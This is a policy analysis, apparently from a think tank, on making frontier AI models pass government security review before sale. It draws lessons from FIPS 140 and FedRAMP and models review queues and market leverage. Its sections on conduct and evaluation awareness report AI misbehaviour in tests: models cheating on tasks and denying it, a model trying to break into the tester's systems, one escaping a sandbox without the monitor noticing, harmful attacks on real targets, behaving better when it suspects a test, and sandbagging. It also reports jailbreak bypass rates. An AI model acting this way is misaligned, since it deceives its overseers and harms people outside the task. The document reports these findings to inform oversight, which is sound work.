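A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that does the encryption inside a larger product, such as a phone or a database. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as though it were not encrypted, so a supplier whose module is unvalidated can lose the sale even if its product is good.

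NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian government. The supplier hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module and sends its report to the programme. Programme officials review the report, send questions to the laboratory and issue a certificate when they are satisfied, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*. The supplier pays the laboratory and, in many cases, also pays a government fee.

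The government's own review has been the bottleneck for years:

| Date | State of the queue |
|---|---|
| 2013 | About ten months, up from seven and a half earlier in the year |
| June 2022 | NIST acknowledges a "significant backlog" |
| February 2024 | Only 19 modules validated under the newest version of the standard since 2022 |
| September 2025 | 236 modules in process and an estimated 15 people to handle them |
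| July 2026 | 244 modules in process, though one supplier reports shorter waits |

SafeLogic's *The Post Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue* gives the figure for 2013, and Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* gives the count of 19. In a presentation for the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) gave the staffing estimate and reported that NIST hoped to eliminate the queue by mid-2026. The count for July 2026 is from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and the report of shorter waits is from Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. The list includes modules that laboratories are correcting, so its length does not prove that waits are long. But in November NIST was still telling suppliers that it would assign reviews "as resources become available".

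ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimated that a certificate could easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. To clear the backlog, the programme issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These lasted two years instead of five, according to the testing laboratory atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. The government kept to its timetable for replacing the old version of the standard. After 21 September 2026, agencies could keep using modules validated under the old version in existing systems but could not buy them for new ones.

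Patching creates a worse problem. A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested, so a module with a security fix has no certificate until the programme approves the change. The programme has shorter procedures for small changes and known vulnerabilities, but until one is complete an agency may have to choose between using a validated module with a known flaw and breaking the rules by using a safer one. By the autumn of 2025 the programme had stopped accepting changed versions of modules validated under the old standard, according to Lawlor, so their suppliers had to seek validation under the new one.

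Validation improves products. By NIST's count, laboratories found security flaws in about half of the first 164 modules they tested, and suppliers had to fix these to get a certificate. Nearly all the modules had errors in their documentation. Laboratories can miss flaws, however, and in 2017 researchers discovered that Infineon chips in certified products were generating keys that an attacker could work out. The years in the queue are harder to justify, since the laboratory has normally finished its tests before the wait begins.

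### FedRAMP and cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. In its traditional process, the provider pays an accredited private assessor to check the service against a long list of security controls. An agency that wants to use the service sponsors it, reads the results and decides whether to accept the risk. The FedRAMP office at GSA then reviews the assessment file so that other agencies can rely on it.

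New companies struggled to find a sponsor, because an agency had little reason to spend months on a service it was not yet allowed to use. Providers often spent years preparing documents, finding a sponsor and waiting, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that by mid-2024 the programme had approved fewer than 350 services in ten years, and that more than 75 others had an agency's approval but were waiting for the central review.

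There are no good figures for the cost of a FedRAMP assessment. Agencies and providers gave the Government Accountability Office estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions for a study published in 2024. In January 2026, more than a decade after the programme began, FedRAMP (2026) proposed requiring providers to report what they pay for assessments. A government that made AI review a condition of contracts could avoid this gap by collecting cost data from the first review.

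FedRAMP approvals became much faster in 2025. The programme completed 144 in the fiscal year that ended in September, cleared its backlog and cut the final review to less than 30 days. It achieved most of this by moving nearly all its staff onto the old queue (FedRAMP, 2025). GovWhitePapers reported that the programme had lost 50 staff and about half its budget over roughly the same period. The number of approvals cannot show whether reviewers became more efficient or less thorough.

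The lasting change is a new process, FedRAMP 20x. It drops the sponsor requirement and replaces much of the written description with automatically collected evidence, for example to show whether a provider has encrypted its data. By September 2025, FedRAMP had approved 12 low-risk services from the 26 submissions to the first pilot. Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x* reports that the process had moved from a pilot to a formal route by 2026.

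FedRAMP has changed products as well as paperwork, because providers must put the controls in place before an assessor can check them. But many providers did this by building a separate version of their service for government customers. The budget office discouraged this in its 2024 memo on the programme because it can leave agencies without the improvements that commercial customers get. An AI developer could respond to a contract condition in the same way, submitting a cautious government model for review and selling a different one to everyone else.

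### What carries over to AI models

| Feature | Where the government uses it | How well it would suit AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Permission by default after 30 days | Encryption exports | Well for developers, who would not suffer from a shortage of reviewers. But a dangerous model could go on sale because nobody finished testing it |
| One assessment for all agencies | FIPS 140 and FedRAMP | Well for dangers that are the same everywhere. Each agency would still have to test the model for its own work |
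| Self-classification of ordinary products | Encryption exports | Well for models far below the frontier. Near the threshold, a developer may not know what its model can do |
| Notice instead of review for published code | Encryption exports | Partly. Officials would get a copy of an open-weight model on release day, too late to prevent its spread |
| A certificate for one exact version | FIPS 140 | Badly. Developers change models often, and a fix could invalidate the certificate |

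A slow review queue would hurt AI developers more than it hurts makers of encryption, whose certificates can last five years. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5. If review had taken as long as FIPS 140 validation, Mythos 5 would have been certified long after Mythos 5.1 replaced it.

The encryption rules sensibly let a company ship patches and upgrades without a new request as long as the encryption works the same way. The company can even lengthen the key if it certifies that it has changed nothing else, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. An engineer can confirm this by looking at the code, but nobody can tell by inspection whether an update to an AI model has changed only what the developer intended. Further training meant to improve the model's programming may also make it better at finding vulnerabilities, and the developer will learn this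 only by testing.

An AI rule would therefore need to define a significant update by test results. One approach, based on FedRAMP's automated checks, would have the developer run a fixed set of tests on every new version and submit the model for another full review only if its scores rose by more than an agreed amount. That would let urgent fixes through, but it would miss any new danger the tests did not cover. The NSA's cyber benchmark would be hard to use as the fixed set while it remained classified.

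The larger difference is that language models are general-purpose. An encryption module does one job, and a laboratory can check its output against the correct answer. No one can list every task a language model could perform, and if testers fail to get it to write a working exploit, a more skilled user may still succeed. FedRAMP assessors check how well a cloud provider protects its customers' data, so a service could meet every requirement while running a model that writes effective malware.

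Customer limits are also harder to copy for AI models. BIS can restrict sales of a network attack tool without affecting people who want to translate a letter. But the same AI model may do both, so BIS would have to restrict particular uses or accept cutting off people who use the model for translation, as it did in June.

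## Can reviewers judge models well enough and fast enough?

A market access condition would make sales depend on a reviewer's findings about what dangerous tasks a model can do, how hard its safeguards are to get past, and how it behaves when no one is directing it closely. Current tests provide useful evidence about capabilities and safeguards but much weaker evidence about behavior. CAISI, the main civilian reviewer, is also so small that a modest rise in submissions could cause long delays.

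### Dangerous capability

A capability test is most informative when the model succeeds, for example by breaking into a copy of a company's network, because success shows that it has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because a better-equipped user might have got the model to succeed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that evaluators have to experiment to find the setup in which a model performs best. They must then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it merely tried every option or failed because the question was faulty.

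A threshold also has to specify a success rate. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded which ones AI agents could finish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took people around 50 minutes, and four times in five on tasks several times shorter. An attacker who can try a hundred times doesn't need a reliable model, so a government threshold set at a high success rate would miss some dangerous models.

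Models sometimes cheat on tests, which can inflate their scores on the intended tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. During one test that the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. An attempt like this is also evidence about cyber risk.

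Reviewers also want to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The methods are still unsettled. NIST has published only a draft of its recommended practices and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### Strength of safeguards

Safeguard tests are good at comparing models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

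Reviewers are less good at showing that a model is safe. UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Fable 5 held up against universal jailbreaks before its release, but Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass within three days. A contract could reasonably require a model to withstand expert attack for a stated number of hours, but not to be impossible to jailbreak.

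The result also depends on who is attacking the model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its discoveries privately, so this is only weak evidence that its testers are less effective.

### The model's own conduct

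In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By then Mythos 5 had been in use for about a month, and government testers had tested a related model, Fable 5, before release.

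A problem that appears in a fifth of runs is easy to find once someone sets up the right exercise, but rare problems need far more testing. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, a reviewer needs about 3,000 runs without misbehaviour, and the result applies only to the kind of situation tested.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

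Reviewers usually rely on monitoring to catch such behaviour, but newer models are harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in UK AISI's pre-release tests. In one experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. The Chinese news site iFeng reported that in the weakest sandbox a pre-release Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

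Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that take about six minutes.

### Why suspicion of a test weakens a pass

In 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. The reviewer would then be certifying behaviour that differs from what customers and the public would get.

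There is some evidence that a model can change its behaviour when it suspects a test, though suspicion alone does not prove that it has. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) put models in a test environment that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

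If a reviewer runs this test ten times and passes any model that never cheats, Fable 5.2 has a 48% chance of passing with information about the test and a 2% chance without it, assuming the runs are independent. It could easily pass review and then cheat in a third of similar situations once deployed.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings and linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the July incident, Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved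 training or because they recognised the test.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, has already declined to give a verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, it cited the model's awareness of testing as a reason it could not assess alignment properly. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internals, so that they can detect suspicions the model does not write down and test how it behaves when they alter its internal state. Without guaranteed access, reviewers would have much less basis for judging a model's conduct.

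Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the scene was simulated. Capability results are less vulnerable than conduct results, at least on older evidence. In late 2025, UK AISI could prompt models to underperform deliberately but had not seen one try to do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A condition based on demonstrated capability therefore rests on firmer evidence than one that requires a certificate of good behaviour.

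### Staff, money and time

CAISI has about 30 staff, by Rasser's count, and about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. The Congressional Research Service noted that the executive order added no money.

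In IFP's larger budget, the staff who build tests cost $24.6 million a year, and monitoring AI progress and running the tests costs another $13.7 million. IFP's method implies less than $6 million for computing. That might not be enough if reviewers have to run thousands of long trials on the largest models, unless developers supply the computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do.

The computers must also be secure. The unpublished framework reportedly keeps models in high-security environments during review, with detailed access logs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Security problems can halt evaluations. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident and could not resume most work until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

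The government as a whole could do more than CAISI's budget suggests. Officials from several agencies would carry out the reviews, and the NSA wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The number of people and computers the NSA would devote to the reviews is not public.

CAISI did about 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month, though an evaluation could be much smaller than a full review. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 in the second week of November, an average gap of about 11 weeks. A 30-day review would take almost 40% of that gap. If all five developers with CAISI agreements released covered models at the same pace, they would submit about two a month, and CAISI has averaged no more than that so far.

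The Congressional Research Service warned that even 30 days may be too short to find some risks. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This avoids testing a version that will soon be out of date, but it leaves developers little time to fix a serious problem before the planned release.

### How a queue grows

Suppose one team reviews one model at a time and takes 15 days on average, so it can finish two reviews in a 30-day month. Submissions arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait before a review starts is 15 × u / (1 − u) days, where u is the share of the team's capacity in use.

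| Submissions a month | Capacity in use | Average wait before review | Average time to a result | Results that take over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15 days | 30 days | 37% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 45 days | 60 days | 61% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 135 days | 150 days | 82% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 285 days | 300 days | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

Raising submissions from one a month to 1.8 makes the average wait nine times as long. The team cannot use idle days to review models that have not yet arrived, so when it has little spare capacity, it takes a long time to clear the backlog from each cluster of submissions. If reviews stopped for two months, as they did at UK AISI, 3.6 models would pile up at 1.8 submissions a month, and a team that can review only 0.2 more models a month than it receives would need about 18 months to catch up.

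The assumptions are somewhat pessimistic. If every review took exactly 15 days, the waits would be half as long, though at 75% of capacity results would still take more than 30 days on average. Developers could also spread reviews out by booking them in advance, but they often want to release soon after a competitor does.

At 1.8 submissions a month, or 90% of one team's capacity, adding a second team to the same queue cuts the average wait from 135 days to about four. A government that made review compulsory would therefore have to either pay for reviewers who are idle much of the time or let models go ahead when the 30 days ran out. A single team with that workload would finish only about one review in five within the 30 days.

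### Secret thresholds and secret partners

Developers also need to trust the result. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but someone familiar with the official briefing told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry officials most.

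The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The government also has no published criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital network or bank that loses out to a rival for early access cannot tell whether it was unqualified or merely out of favour. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

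Publishing the test questions could help attackers, and a developer could also train a model on them to raise or lower its score without changing the underlying danger. Secrecy might also make a test harder for a model to recognise. Officials could keep the questions classified and still publish the kinds of harm they test for, the success rate that counts as dangerous, the number of attempts a model gets and the margin of error. A developer might then aim just below the threshold, so reviewers would need to look closely at models near it.

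### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The federation's candidates for independent assessor include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of AI developers.

However, these centres depend on the Defense Department for funding. This would matter little in most reviews, but Anthropic could reasonably doubt the neutrality of a Pentagon-funded assessor while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Letting the developer choose among several centres, or request a second assessment from another, would help. Requiring the assessor to tell Congress when it disagrees with the NSA would also help.

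The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the centres' existing contracts and facilities make this manageable. The effect on waiting times depends on how officials use the centres. If the NSA repeats a centre's tests, the developer waits in two queues. It would be better for the centres to do the testing and the NSA to check only a sample before deciding, since this would give the government several testing teams, provided that the centres all use the same tests and occasionally assess the same model to check that their results agree.

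### Which updates need a new review

A small change in version number can hide a large change in behaviour, as it did between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in peralice's test. Reviewers should instead look at what the developer changed and repeat the tests that the change could affect:

- **Further training:** repeat a short set of capability and conduct tests, with a full review only if the results are much worse.
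- **Weaker safeguards, or access without them for new users:** repeat the jailbreak tests and reconsider who should have access.
- **New tools, such as internet access:** repeat the capability and conduct tests, because the same model can now do more.
- **An urgent fix or stronger safeguards:** let the developer release the change immediately and tell the reviewer afterwards.
- **No change for six months:** check the model against any better tests or attack methods discovered since the last review.

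Partial review, like CAISI's check of Fable 5's new safeguards in June, would also save reviewers time. Suppose developers submit one new model and two updates a month. A 15-day review of each would take 45 days, more than one team can do in a month. If each update needed only a two-day retest, the total would be 19 days, or about 63% of the team's capacity. Developers could run most retests themselves, but they would have an incentive to report that little had changed, so the reviewer should repeat some retests without telling them in advance which ones.

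## How much leverage the two markets give, and who bears the cost

A developer deciding whether to submit a model for a 30-day review will compare what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose by refusing. For the largest developers, direct federal sales are too small to make refusal expensive. Foreign sales are large enough, but an export ban would also harm foreign customers, many of whom could switch to models that American rules barely affect.

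### What federal sales are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's was to run for two years and did not commit the Pentagon to spending the full amount. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's stock offering documents, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.956 billion. That is about $184 million a day, so the agreement's maximum value equaled about 26 hours of sales. For OpenAI, $200 million was 1.5% of its 2025 revenue, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts at $13.07 billion.

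Civilian agencies paid even less. In 2025 GSA negotiated introductory deals in which OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1, Google charged 47 cents per agency and xAI charged 42 cents. A developer that loses a $1 contract mainly loses the chance to charge full price later, once agency staff depend on its product.

*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026. Federal AI awards were $3.3 billion in 2022. Even if they had tripled since then and these two companies had won all of them, the awards would have equalled only about a tenth of the companies' revenue.

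Developers that also sell other things to the government would have more to lose if the condition applied to the whole company. Google and Microsoft share a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $9 billion with Amazon and Oracle. SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches military satellites, and in 2025 the Space Force assigned it launches worth an expected $5.9 billion. But the Pentagon could hardly refuse to buy SpaceX launches because of an unreviewed AI model, since it has few other ways to get its satellites into orbit.

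### Pressure through contractors and cloud companies

*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙, cites Reuters' finding in the offering documents that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or $2.16 billion, came from sales of Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023. Both companies are federal contractors. If a rule barred contractors from dealing with developers that skipped review, the share of Anthropic's revenue at risk would rise from less than 1% to nearly half.

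The damage could go beyond sales, because Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. A developer that lost its cloud suppliers might be unable to run its models for anyone. It would still owe money under its other contracts. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months.

This is the strongest form of purchasing pressure and the hardest to defend in law. It would closely resemble Pete Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

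Customers may also avoid a developer because it is in trouble with the government, even if nobody orders them to. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning of possible "material revenue losses". These warnings do not show that customers left, because companies can be sued for leaving risks out of a prospectus and so list unlikely ones too.

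Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.555 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the Pentagon's designation. The dispute did not stop customers from buying, but Judge Rita Lin had suspended most of the government's measures before that quarter began, so the figures do not show how a lasting ban would have affected revenue.

### Foreign users and foreign revenue

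In September 2025 nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to The Star's *Anthropic to triple international workforce as AI models drive growth outside US* (2025). Only about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the country, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a newswire brief on the offering documents. The brief also reports that less than 20% of revenue came from subscriptions. Most of the money therefore came from businesses that paid for what they used, which helps to explain the gap.

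If foreign customers still provided a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, they paid it about $5.7 billion. At that rate, each quarter of a ban on serving them would cost the company about 28 times the Pentagon agreement's full ceiling.

The loss would be greater if the developer could not tell foreign users from American ones. Anthropic has a better chance of telling them apart among its large customers. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and provided 74% of its revenue. Anthropic could write nationality checks into their contracts and make them responsible for which employees used the model. The roughly 40 million smaller customers who provided the rest would be much harder to check.

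Since the June shutdown, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer noted. Checks based on that data would weaken the government's leverage, because a developer that could block only foreign nationals would lose less by refusing review.

### A 30-day delay against each loss

Consider a developer about the size of Anthropic that has a new model ready. The example assumes that:

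- revenue stays at the third-quarter rate, or $67.8 billion a year, with a third from abroad;
- federal sales are $100 million a year, which spreads the Pentagon ceiling evenly over two years;
- the new model would raise revenue by 10% in every market from the day of its release;
- older models stay on sale, and no customer leaves during the wait.

| What the developer does | What it loses | Revenue lost |
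|---|---|---|
| Waits 30 days for review | The extra 10% for 30 days | $560 million |
| Refuses and loses federal sales | All federal sales for a year | $100 million |
| Refuses and cannot sell the new model abroad | The extra 10% on foreign sales for a year | $2.3 billion |
| Refuses and loses its cloud resellers | 47% of sales for a year, if half of those customers buy directly instead | $15.9 billion |
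| Refuses and cannot sell any model abroad | All foreign sales for a year | $22.6 billion |

A developer that stood to lose only its direct federal sales would save money by refusing review, because those sales would have to be more than five times as large to outweigh the cost of one 30-day delay. A company of this size could afford the delay. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, slightly more than one delay would cost. If the developer released a model every 11 weeks and waited 30 days each time, the delays would cost about $2.6 billion a year, or 4% of revenue.

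Waiting costs 30 days of the new model's extra revenue from all markets. A year's ban on foreign sales of the model costs a third of the extra revenue for 365 days, which equals about 122 days of it from all markets, or about four times as much as waiting. This ratio does not depend on the 10% figure.

But the developer may replace a model within a year. If it did so after 11 weeks, a ban on selling the model abroad would lose it the equivalent of only 26 days, slightly less than waiting for review. A developer in a hurry could therefore benefit from skipping review once. If it skipped review of the next model too, its foreign customers would be two models behind, and the loss over that model's 11 weeks would rise to about 51 days, so skipping review every time would soon cost more than waiting.

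The least realistic assumption is that no customers leave during the wait. Sacra observes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. If a month's delay sent 2% of the developer's revenue to a competitor for a year, it would add almost $1.4 billion to the cost of the delay, bringing it to $1.9 billion. That is not far below the loss from a year without foreign sales of the new model. Requiring review of every leading American model would prevent some of that switching, but customers could still move to foreign models or open-weight ones.

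For a small supplier, losing a federal contract can cost far more than delaying a release. Suppose Calloway, the fictional company that sells its model to the Department of Veterans Affairs for $6 million a year, has total revenue of $30 million. On the same assumptions, a 30-day delay would cost it about $250,000, while losing the contract would cost 24 times as much. Calloway would almost certainly accept review if it could afford the engineers and computing power that reviewers need. A contract condition therefore puts the most pressure on small suppliers that depend on federal work, although their models are much less likely to have the dangerous capabilities that justify the review.

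### Who bore the cost in June

Foreign customers had no time to prepare for the June shutdown. HSF Kramer advised businesses to check their suppliers' contracts and plan for losing an important AI tool without warning. Such plans cost money even if the tool stays available. A company that keeps a second model ready has to test its software on both and repeat the tests whenever either changes.

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank on US-European relations, argued that allied governments had learned that Washington could use access to AI for foreign policy. A ministry that builds its services on an American model has to consider whether a dispute it has no part in could stop them. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) expected some foreign customers to drift towards suppliers in their own countries, but thought Europe had no real alternative to the American models.

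Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list several quick responses abroad. The day after the shutdown, China's Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers around the world to use open-weight models for more control.

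Frontier models take so long to train that Z.ai and Rio must have started work before the June order. Even if the timing was no coincidence, as Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude, the order at most changed when the two developers released their models and how they advertised them. The same is true of two government-backed projects that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite, Singapore's national model and K2 Think from the United Arab Emirates, whose developers had already chosen Qwen in 2025. Buyers were looking elsewhere before the order, which gave them another reason to do so.

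These examples also show that dependence can shift rather than end. A country that builds a national model on Qwen can keep running it whatever the US government does, but it may still rely on Alibaba for the next major improvement.

Foreign staff also bore some of the burden. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. An export rule would lock out a smaller share, since it would not apply to citizens or green card holders. Even so, a laboratory could lose the engineers who understand a model best just when reviewers need their help. An exemption for vetted employees, like the one Commerce granted on 26 June, would avoid most of these problems.

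### Open-weight and Chinese models

The threat of losing federal contracts does not affect a Chinese developer that has none, and such a developer does not need an American licence to publish a model in China. American open-weight developers also avoid much of the export pressure, because published weights generally fall outside the export regulations.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models, gives some idea of how popular Chinese models have become. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and cautions that these do not correspond directly to users or spending. A cheap model can process far more text for the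 same money. OpenRouter's customers also choose a service built for switching, so they are probably more willing to change models than a bank or a government ministry.

American companies use Chinese models in their own products. Composer 2.5, a model in the coding tool Cursor, is based on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Fireworks, an American hosting company, runs Moonshot's later Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and offers not to keep customers' data. Customers can therefore use a Chinese model without sending data to China, which removes one of the main reasons to avoid it.

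A contract condition could still cover Chinese models by requiring review of any model a federal supplier uses, whoever made it. Reviewers could test published weights without the developer's help. The review would protect the agency's systems but would not affect private use, because a small business in Brazil that runs Kimi K3 has no contract or export licence that the US government could withhold.

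A condition that pushed customers towards such models could make misuse easier, since DeepSeek's safeguards did much worse than American ones in CAISI's tests. Someone running downloaded weights can also remove the safeguards completely, and the developer has no account to suspend.

Anthropic made a similar argument about competition in its prospectus. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises its warning that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster. But China also requires a company to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers a generative AI service to the public there. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. China's developers kept up a fast pace under this system, so compulsory review need not stop an industry from growing. The Chinese rules are not a substitute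 for testing whether a model can break into a network, because officials concentrate on political and other forbidden content, and the rules do not cover services that a company offers only abroad.

Beijing can restrict exports too. Its catalogue of controlled technologies has included some AI techniques since 2020, when it added personalised recommendation technology during the dispute over TikTok's sale. A foreign business that uses a Chinese model as an online service therefore faces the same kind of risk that Anthropic's customers faced in June. Downloaded weights are safer because no government can recall the copies, though Beijing could withhold the next version.

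### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement covers larger public contracts among the members that have joined it, which include the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan but not China. For purchases it covers, an agency must treat suppliers from other countries in the agreement no worse than domestic ones. It may set only the conditions that are essential to show that a bidder can perform the contract.

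An agency could test the model it plans to buy and still meet these rules if every supplier had the same access to the test. If the French developer Mistral wanted to bid, and CAISI reviewed American models first or the NSA refused to share its threshold with a foreign company, France and the European Union would have good grounds to complain. Requiring Mistral to submit every unreleased model to an American intelligence agency would be even harder to defend, because the buying agency can judge whether Mistral can do the job without seeing its other products. The agreement does have exceptions for purchases indispensable to national security, and the United States excluded some purchases when it joined.

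The General Agreement on Trade in Services gives foreign customers little protection. In the sectors they listed, its members promised to let foreign suppliers into their markets, but they did not generally promise to let their own companies sell abroad. These market-access commitments protect suppliers, so they offer little to a Canadian firm that loses access to Claude as a customer. Trade rules on goods prohibit many export restrictions, and that prohibition clearly covers chips, but WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded file is a good or a service.

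If another government did bring a case, the United States would probably invoke the security exceptions in both the goods and the services agreements. These let a member do what "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country decides for itself when the exceptions apply, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

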